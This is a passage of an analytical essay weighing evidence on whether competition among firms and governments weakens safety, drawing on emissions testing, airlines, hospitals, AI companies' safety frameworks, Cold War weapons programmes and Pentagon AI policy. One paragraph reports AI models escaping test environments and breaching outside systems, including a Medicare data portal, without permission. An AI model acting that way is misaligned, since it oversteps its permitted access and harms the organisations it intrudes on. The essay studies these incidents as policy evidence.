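In New York, the state licenses private garages to test car emissions, and these garages compete for customers. Drivers want their cars to pass, and a garage that fails a car may lose years of repair work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. Each extra rival raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so about one in every hundred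 cars that should have failed passed for each extra rival.

Garages in busy areas might pass more cars because they see better ones or learn tricks from their neighbours, so Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or a university's vans. These garages had no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. Competition also raised the pass rate for cars built before 2001, which the rules made easier to cheat on, but had little effect on newer cars. Together, these results are strong evidence that competition caused the cheating.

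New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones, perhaps because about three-quarters of the new ones closed within two years. The first nearby rival had roughly three times the average effect, so this kind of pressure can appear even in an industry with few firms, such as frontier AI.

### Airlines and hospitals

The airline evidence often cited in this debate is mostly about how profitability, rather than competition, affects safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was one standard deviation higher (7.6 percentage points), its accident rate the following year was about 7.4 per cent lower. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. Because accidents are so rare, the main estimate was only borderline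 statistically significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years.

The link was clearest at small airlines, and Rose found none at the largest, possibly because regulators watch them more closely. But an airline can also lose money because fuel is expensive or its managers are bad, so low profits don't show that it faces strong competition.

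The deregulation of US airlines in 1978 was a partial test of how competition affects safety. The government stopped controlling fares and routes but kept its safety rules. Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, counted 6.3 fatal accidents a year before deregulation and 3.8 after. Flying was getting safer anyway as aircraft and air traffic control improved, so the fall doesn't show that competition helped. But both findings suggest that competition need not make a dangerous industry less safe if safety rules stay in place.

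A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, however, found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their targets, according to BYU, where its author worked. The chance of an accident was 7 per cent lower for every 10 per cent that profits were above or below the target. An airline just short of its target may be tempted to make a small saving on maintenance, whereas one that is far behind knows that the saving won't be enough. If AI companies behave similarly, they may be most dangerous when they are close to taking or losing the lead.

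Competition has made some services safer. In 2006 England's National Health Service told doctors to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals and began paying hospitals according to each patient's diagnosis. Martin Gaynor and colleagues compared hospitals with many neighbours to isolated ones, which faced little new pressure. *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (American Economic Association, 2016) reports that heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, with no detectable increase in spending.

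An earlier experiment with competition in the NHS had gone badly. In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage studied the 1990s, when hospitals competed mainly on price and buyers had little information about quality. Hospitals in more competitive areas had shorter waiting times, which buyers could easily see, but they let other things get worse, and more of their heart attack patients died. The two NHS studies are useful to compare because they cover the same health service and the same illness. However, the 2006 reforms changed payment, information and patients' choices at about the same time, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

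Competition may also make workers safer. A study summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023), a Columbia Law School site, found that companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. But injuries to workers are visible to employers and cost them money, so companies may not take the same care to protect strangers.

### When does competition make safety better?

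The NHS paid hospitals fixed prices after 2006, and their care improved. New York also fixed the price of emissions tests, but its garages cheated more when they had rivals. When prices are fixed, firms compete on whatever else their customers want, so the effect on safety depends on whether customers can tell how safe a product is and whether they are the ones who get hurt if it is unsafe.

| | What customers or peers can see | Who bears most of the harm | Effect of more competition |
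|---|---|---|---|
| **Protein structures** | Quality scores, but being first earns most of the credit | Scientists who must repeat the work | Lower quality |
| **Emissions tests** | Whether the car passed | Everyone who breathes the air | More cheating |
| **NHS hospitals, 1990s** | Waiting times, but little about quality | Patients | Shorter waits, more deaths |
| **NHS hospitals after 2006** | Waiting times, and enough about quality to affect choices | Patients | Fewer deaths |
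| **Airlines after 1978** | Crashes, but not maintenance | Passengers, crew and the airline | No clear effect |

AI products fall into more than one of these rows. A business that buys an AI product can see when the model gives wrong answers or an agent deletes files, and it suffers the consequences, so competition should push companies to fix such faults. But customers can't see how likely a model is to help a stranger make a biological weapon, and the victims would mostly not be customers, so competition gives companies little reason to spend money on reducing that risk.

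Some customers would prefer weaker safeguards, much as drivers prefer a garage that is lenient in inspections. A model that refuses dangerous requests will sometimes refuse harmless ones too, and an annoyed user can switch to a rival in minutes. We should therefore expect competition to make AI products more reliable but weaken precautions against rare harms to people other than the customer. A company's claim that the market rewards safety may be true of reliability without applying to those precautions.

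### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will require if they find them. These promises are mostly voluntary, and two companies have included provisions about their competitors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on AI abilities that could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. When OpenAI updated the framework on 15 April 2025, the company said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". According to Fortune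 (2025), the clause was one of the main targets of the framework's critics.

OpenAI can defend the clause by arguing, as supporters of racing do, that restraint by one side achieves little if a rival releases something similar. But the argument is weaker for a company with very many users, because it may make a dangerous ability available to people who would never have looked for the rival's model.

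The conditions are also less protective than they look if several companies adopt them. Suppose three careful developers have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases a dangerous system with safeguards that score 3. One of the careful companies could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the newcomer, and the other two could follow. None of them would have broken a promise, but their safeguards would have fallen almost to the level of the least careful company's. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but the company that wants to release its model also assesses the risk.

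The clause isolates the effect of competition unusually well because it applies only when a rival does something. But it shows only that OpenAI has allowed itself to act, not whether it has done so.

Anthropic went further by withdrawing a promise to pause. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

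Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces a fixed trigger for stopping with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provision for external review, and recommendations for the whole industry. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to TIME, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The earlier promise to stop has thus become a promise to delay under conditions that Anthropic itself judges.

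Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The lack of regulation makes competition a stronger reason, because a law that required every company to pause would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone.

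Anthropic also had other reasons for changing the policy. In announcing the revision, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned from more than two years of using the policy, including about the policy's shortcomings. A fixed trigger is hard to apply if nobody can measure the risk well enough to tell whether a model has reached it. Pausing is also expensive, and a company looks better blaming its rivals than admitting it wanted the revenue. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the competitive-pressure explanation leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". He reports that many outsiders consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises.

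This is the best AI evidence that competition weakens safety commitments. Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about AI risk, dropped its most demanding promise, a promise to pause, and named competition as a reason. The evidence is still much weaker than the emissions study because there was no similar developer without rivals to compare with Anthropic. Dropping the promise also harms safety only if Anthropic later continues when it would otherwise have stopped.

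### Shorter tests, departing staff and low grades

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, when they had previously had several months. The Decoder noted in April 2025 that the framework update came soon after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023.

Companies may spend less time on safety testing because they are rushing or because their tools have improved. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests, supplemented by deeper reviews, and a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks. Companies also release new models more often than they did in 2023, so each may differ less from the last and need less testing. But automated tests are designed to detect dangers that somebody has already thought of, and people need time to find the others.

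The reports are therefore decent evidence that testing time fell, but only moderate evidence that competition was the cause. A more convincing study would compare OpenAI's launches when a rival was about to release a model with its other launches. If testing was shorter in the first group, better tools would be unlikely to explain the difference.

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, including members of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. The researchers complained that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety, and Tan cites their departures as evidence that companies are trading safety for speed. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team and soon joined Anthropic, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

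A company with no competitors might also prefer a profitable product to expensive safety research, so Leike's complaint could be true without a race. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI later that year, did blame competition. He called an AGI race "a very risky gamble" and warned that even if one laboratory wanted to be responsible, others could cut corners to catch up.

People who resign know things that outsiders don't, and they usually give up money to leave, so their accounts deserve some weight. But they are a selected group, since satisfied colleagues had no reason to speak publicly. OpenAI was also recovering from a bitter leadership dispute, in which its board had dismissed Altman and then taken him back. The resignations show that some well-informed people thought the company was neglecting safety, but they are weak evidence about what caused any neglect.

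Outside experts have given AI companies low grades for safety. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index, a panel of these experts gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI received a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control, in either that edition or the next one in December. The institute campaigns for limits on superintelligence, so it is not neutral about what counts as good practice, though it publishes its criteria.

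These scores are almost useless for isolating the effect of competition. All the companies compete in much the same market, so the differences in their scores must come mainly from something else, such as their leaders' beliefs, their resources or their home country's laws. The companies may have received low grades for controlling powerful AI because they are rushing, or because nobody yet knows how to do it. The index could become more useful if it ran for many years, because researchers could then see whether a company's grade fell when its rivals caught up.

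### Have companies held anything back?

Competition does not always force companies to release a model as soon as it is ready to sell. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, by its own account, decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic made Claude publicly available the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the models already available to the public had become smaller.

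The episode supports both sides. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, which the simplest account of a race would not predict. But it held back only until a rival had released something similar, and the reason it gave resembles the argument for OpenAI's competitor clause. The order of events makes this better evidence about competition than most of the items above, although by then Anthropic was also a young company that needed customers.

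In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years, and Sam Altman said it needed more safety tests. Open models are a special case because the developer can't recall them once people have downloaded them. The delay also lasted only a few weeks, and any company whose product is late for another reason would rather call it a safety delay. The limited first release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 is not evidence of voluntary restraint, because the government had asked for it.

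Companies have also disclosed embarrassing failures, which they would presumably have kept quiet if they cared only about customers. Mascellino describes four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their models had also reached beyond their tests.

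It may not have been able to stay silent, however. The owner of a system that an AI has broken into might discover the intrusion and announce it first. The reporting duty in California's SB 53 also makes complete secrecy riskier. Some of the disclosures have also been slow. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but that the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

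The disclosures are evidence against the strongest version of the race-to-the-bottom argument, in which companies hide every problem that might cost them a sale. They provide much less evidence about precautions taken beforehand. The incidents show that several companies' test environments were not secure enough, but blaming competition would require knowing whether engineers had skipped a check to meet a deadline or had made a mistake.

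### Proposals to slow down together

Leaders of AI companies say competition constrains them. In early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. By the end of the year OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how companies might limit the pace of development together.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

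Companies that agree on a limit for their models need a common way to measure them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model has low perplexity when it gives high probability to the words that actually come next, and in general more capable models score lower. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and applies to almost any language model.

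Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

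The proposals fit the theory that competition is holding back safety, because a company under pressure from rivals would want a rule that also binds those rivals. But a company near the front might want the same rule to protect its position, and either company might hope to avoid a stricter law. The companies have given up nothing so far by proposing limits. The evidence would be much stronger if one of them delayed a valuable model under an agreed limit while a company outside the agreement was catching up.

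An evaluator would also have to check the scores, and New York's experience is a warning against letting each company choose and pay its own, as the White House Accord apparently does. An evaluator that fails a model could lose the customer to a more lenient one, so competition among evaluators could weaken a limit meant to protect companies from competition with each other. Evaluators chosen by a regulator, or assigned at random and paid from a common fund, would have less reason to let a model pass.

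## Does rivalry make governments weaken safety?

Governments competed to build dangerous technology long before AI companies did. They faced deadlines, and missing one could seem to put the whole country at risk, whereas New York's garages could lose customers to a more lenient competitor. Governments may also relax the rules for their own companies to help them compete with foreign ones.

### Accidents in the nuclear and space races

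The Soviet Union built its first plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals, in the late 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb. Early in 1949, leaking tubes forced the managers to shut down the reactor. Uranium was scarce, so workers pulled out the highly radioactive fuel and sorted it for reuse, and many received dangerous doses. The reactor was running again in about two months. The plant also poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their drinking water. These harms are strongly linked to rivalry, because a government that could wait would have had safer choices.

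The case for blaming rivalry is much weaker for the explosion at Mayak on 29 September 1957, eight years after the first Soviet bomb test. The cooling system of a waste tank had failed, the waste dried out and the tank blew up. The authorities eventually evacuated more than 10,000 people. The arms race explains why the plant had produced so much waste so quickly, but a country with no rival could also have neglected the cooling system.

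On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because a form of lithium they had thought was almost inert added greatly to the blast. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

The Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 gave the Americans a reason to hurry, but the error about lithium came from ignorance, and scientists working slowly might have made it too. Rivalry better explains the decision to go ahead when forecasts showed the winds becoming less favourable. Even that is uncertain, since any large test is expensive to postpone. The Americans had moved the people of Rongelap, the worst-affected inhabited atoll, before much smaller tests in 1946, but did not move them before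 the 1954 test.

Three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, died on 27 January 1967 when a fire broke out in their Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA's review board found faulty wiring and poor quality control, and noted that nobody had classified the test as hazardous.

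The board that investigated the Apollo 1 fire did not blame rivalry with the Soviet Union. But President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade largely to beat the Soviets, and that deadline put pressure on NASA. Gene Kranz, a flight director, recalled telling his staff after the fire that they had been "too gung ho about the schedule". NASA had also used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft without a fire, so overconfidence probably contributed as much as haste.

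Soyuz 1 is the strongest case for blaming rivalry. Vladimir Komarov died on 24 April 1967 when the new Soviet spacecraft's parachutes failed. All three earlier attempts to fly the spacecraft without a crew had gone badly wrong. Those failures are well documented, though the popular story that engineers listed 203 faults before the launch rests on a disputed account. The Soviet Union had not launched a cosmonaut for two years, while American astronauts had flown ten missions, and Soviet leaders wanted a spectacular docking of two ships. The fiftieth anniversary of the revolution was also approaching, so rivalry with the Americans was not the only reason to hurry.

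Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union flew another crew until October 1968. NASA used the time to redesign the hatch and remove flammable material. It paused crewed flights for more than twenty months and still won the race to the Moon in July 1969, although it helped that the Soviets had stopped too.

These accidents can't show how much danger rivalry added, because deadlines are dangerous whatever their source, and a foreign rival is just one common source. In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in freezing weather over the objections of a contractor's engineers, and seven people died. A presidential commission found that pressure to keep an ambitious schedule had contributed, though NASA was no longer racing the Soviets to anything comparable.

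### Locks on nuclear weapons

A rival can also give a government reason to make its weapons safer. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Without them, a rogue officer or an ally might start a war with the Soviet Union that the United States did not want. For the same reason, the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had locks, and American officials let the Soviets know about the basic idea.

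The superpowers still had to weigh safety against readiness. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that a code could never delay a launch. The Air Force has disputed this. The Soviets built a system called the "dead hand" to get a retaliatory order through if an attack killed their leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

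Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study looks at when the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. In Hatz's summary, sharing depended on how complex the technology was and how far the two sides trusted each other. An American could explain the idea of a coded lock in conversation, but more complex technology requires engineers from both countries to work together, and each side risks exposing secrets about its weapons.

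Political rivalry can end even established cooperation. In 2016 the United States and China jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official contact on the subject. Experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026, but unofficially.

By Ding's reasoning, an American AI lab could warn a Chinese lab about a faulty test environment while revealing very little, but helping the Chinese lab build a monitoring system for its most advanced model would require each lab to give the other much more access.

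Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use nuclear history to argue that a race does not excuse lower standards. They point out that American engineers developed formal risk analysis during the nuclear arms race. One pioneer, Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers now use a supposed race with China to justify replacing such limits with looser ones that they choose themselves.

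The example shows that a country with a dangerous rival can set limits on risk, but Starr's limit was for civilian power stations. The governments that built Mayak and tested Castle Bravo did not ask the villagers or islanders what risk they would accept. Military AI is more like those weapons programmes, because armed forces also develop much of it in secret and many of the people it could harm have no say.

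### "Speed wins"

On 9 January, Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). The memorandum calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". It names no rival country and assumes that the United States is already ahead. The phrase "AI arms race" appears in an instruction to buy software whose parts the armed forces can replace quickly.

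Several of the orders affect safety. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to remove, along with obstacles in contracting, hiring and data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and they must treat this as a main criterion when buying AI. They must also report monthly on how fast the leading projects are deploying AI, but the unclassified text does not require equivalent reports on errors or accidents.

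Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define "alignment", which could mean that an AI system does what its operators intend, or merely that different offices agree. On either reading, Hegseth was telling officials to accept more risk because they were in a race. This is better evidence of motive than historians have for most of the accidents above, but it is not evidence that anyone has been harmed.

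Hegseth described the policy in similar terms in a speech. He said that barriers, including testing, "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

He has a point, because delay can also harm people. If the American military lags as far behind commercial AI as Paul Scharre thinks, soldiers are going without tools that might protect them. Annett and Giordano write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, also thinks the department has used too little AI. Some of the paperwork surely adds nothing to safety.

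But the 30-day target makes careful testing hard, since a new model can fail in ways the old one did not. That risk may be tolerable for a model that drafts office documents, but the strategy also covers AI agents for managing battles, including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The memorandum sets the same target for both, though a sensible rule would allow much more time for updating battle-management agents than for updating office models.

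Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This pressure came from the company's own government, as a customer, rather than from competitors.

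### Cuts to the weapons-testing office

Congress created an independent office to oversee weapons testing in 1983, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. The Senate had voted for it 91 to 5 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress evidently did not consider rivalry with the Soviet Union a reason to skip testing.

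On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says that the cuts would remove redundant work, save more than $300 million a year and help get weapons to soldiers quickly. It doesn't mention AI or a foreign rival.

The size of the cut depends on what is counted. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that 94 people worked in the office before the order. Warren and other members of Congress, using government auditors' figures, say that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while the weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173. By those figures, the office went from about one civilian post for every two programmes to about one for every six.

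GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had simplified some processes but left the office less able to do its job. Remaining staff said they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster route for buying weapons. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on that route, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

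The AI race doesn't explain this cut well, because the cut came more than seven months before the AI strategy and affects ships and missiles as much as software. An administration that wanted a smaller government would probably have made it anyway. But the cut makes the later push for speed riskier, because fewer independent people are left to notice when a new system doesn't work. Congress has since told the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Warren and her colleagues say the audit shows that it is not doing so.

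### A command that buys its own drones

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. It also wants Congress to give the command some of a military service's powers, including some control over what it buys. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a memo obtained by Vincent.

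Hegseth's main reason for the command is that Ukraine has shown the value of adapting quickly. When Hegseth announced it, Vincent reported that he wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to improve weapons together, with more decisions made close to the front. This could make weapons safer in some ways. Drone operators would find faults early, and more of them should understand what their drones can do because the armed forces are creating specialist careers in robotics.

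The drawback is that one organisation might choose a weapon, decide that it is ready and then use it. Its soldiers would soon complain about drones that crash or miss. Independent testing matters because the soldiers are less likely to learn that a drone has hit the wrong people, and those people can't complain to the command.

The team preparing the command is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows helped defeat a larger French army, in a war that, as Vincent points out, France eventually won.

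### What safeguards remain?

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons' hardware and software must also be rigorously checked. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber weapons.

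The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons also doesn't require a person to approve each attack, though many people believe it does. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, explains that senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive either review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. This exception is reasonable in a war, but Hegseth has told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" in peacetime. An official who took that literally could treat almost any need as urgent.

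Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on military and intelligence AI ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says this is the policy's first fixed revision schedule. Regular reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but the stated aim, as quoted by Senator Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced human control. The directive's 2023 version also limits where autonomous weapons may operate and requires a way to stop them.

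Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official under Biden, is less worried. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusts the military to put reliability first, though he would like Congress to require human judgment by law. His confidence has some basis because commanders don't want weapons that might hit their own side. A law would be harder to weaken than a directive, since the Barrier Removal Board can waive many of the Pentagon's own rules but not requirements set by Congress.

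### Do governments lower standards to compete?

Governments have competed to attract factories for much longer than they have competed over AI, so researchers have been able to test whether that competition leads to a race to the bottom on pollution and labour rules.

Research on American states only partly supports the idea that rivalry makes governments weaken safety. David Konisky found in 2007 that states changed how strictly they enforced federal pollution laws in response to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment. But they followed their competitors towards stricter as well as laxer enforcement, whereas a simple race to the bottom would lead only to laxer enforcement.

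The evidence on labour standards is somewhat more worrying. In a 2013 study of 135 countries over 18 years, Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati found that when standards fell elsewhere, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The pattern was clearer in enforcement than in laws, and strongest where standards were already weak. In a 2007 study of developing countries, Layna Mosley and Saika Uno found that countries with more foreign investment tended to treat workers better, while those more dependent on trade tended to treat them worse. The effect of competition therefore seems to depend on whether countries are competing for investment or trade.

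If AI follows the same pattern, counting new laws will miss much of the damage, because a government can keep a safety rule but cut the staff who enforce it. Hegseth did something similar when he kept the testing office but left it with a fraction of its staff.

Competition can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" in 1995. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers didn't want to lose such a large market, and once they had designed cleaner cars they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. Other states then adopted California's rules.

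A government's rules can change what companies do abroad when its market is too large to abandon and selling a different version elsewhere is expensive. AI companies can easily vary a chatbot's answers by country, so a rule about those answers may have little effect abroad. A rule that a company must test its main model for dangerous abilities before release should spread more easily, because training a separate model for each market would cost far too much. The company could still leave a small market or release the model there later.

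The effect is also weaker for dangers that arise before anything is on sale. California could ban the sale of dirty cars, but market access gives a country less direct control over a foreign laboratory that trains a dangerous model and keeps it for its own use.

### The renamed AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It was to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, and to leave out bias and freedom of speech. The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change.

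The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would still test models for cybersecurity, biological weapons and chemical weapons risks, but would also assess rivals' AI systems and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

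The American institute had relied on voluntary agreements with companies, so it had no binding standards to lower, even though Lutnick's statement sounds like a government lowering its rules to compete. The California effect doesn't apply either, since neither institute could keep an unsafe model off the market. The American change fits the arms-race comparison better in another respect, because it assigned part of a safety body to examine the rival's products.

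In Britain, rivalry with China is a less convincing explanation. The government wanted investment from American AI companies and good relations with Trump, and it announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day it renamed the institute. That is closer to countries competing for factories than to an arms race. The institute kept its work on the most catastrophic risks, so people who worry mainly about those lost less than people who worry about discrimination.

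The new names are therefore weak evidence that either government reduced its protection against catastrophe. Better evidence would come from checking whether the institutes still get models before release, with enough time and staff to test them properly, and whether they publish results that embarrass a company from their own country.
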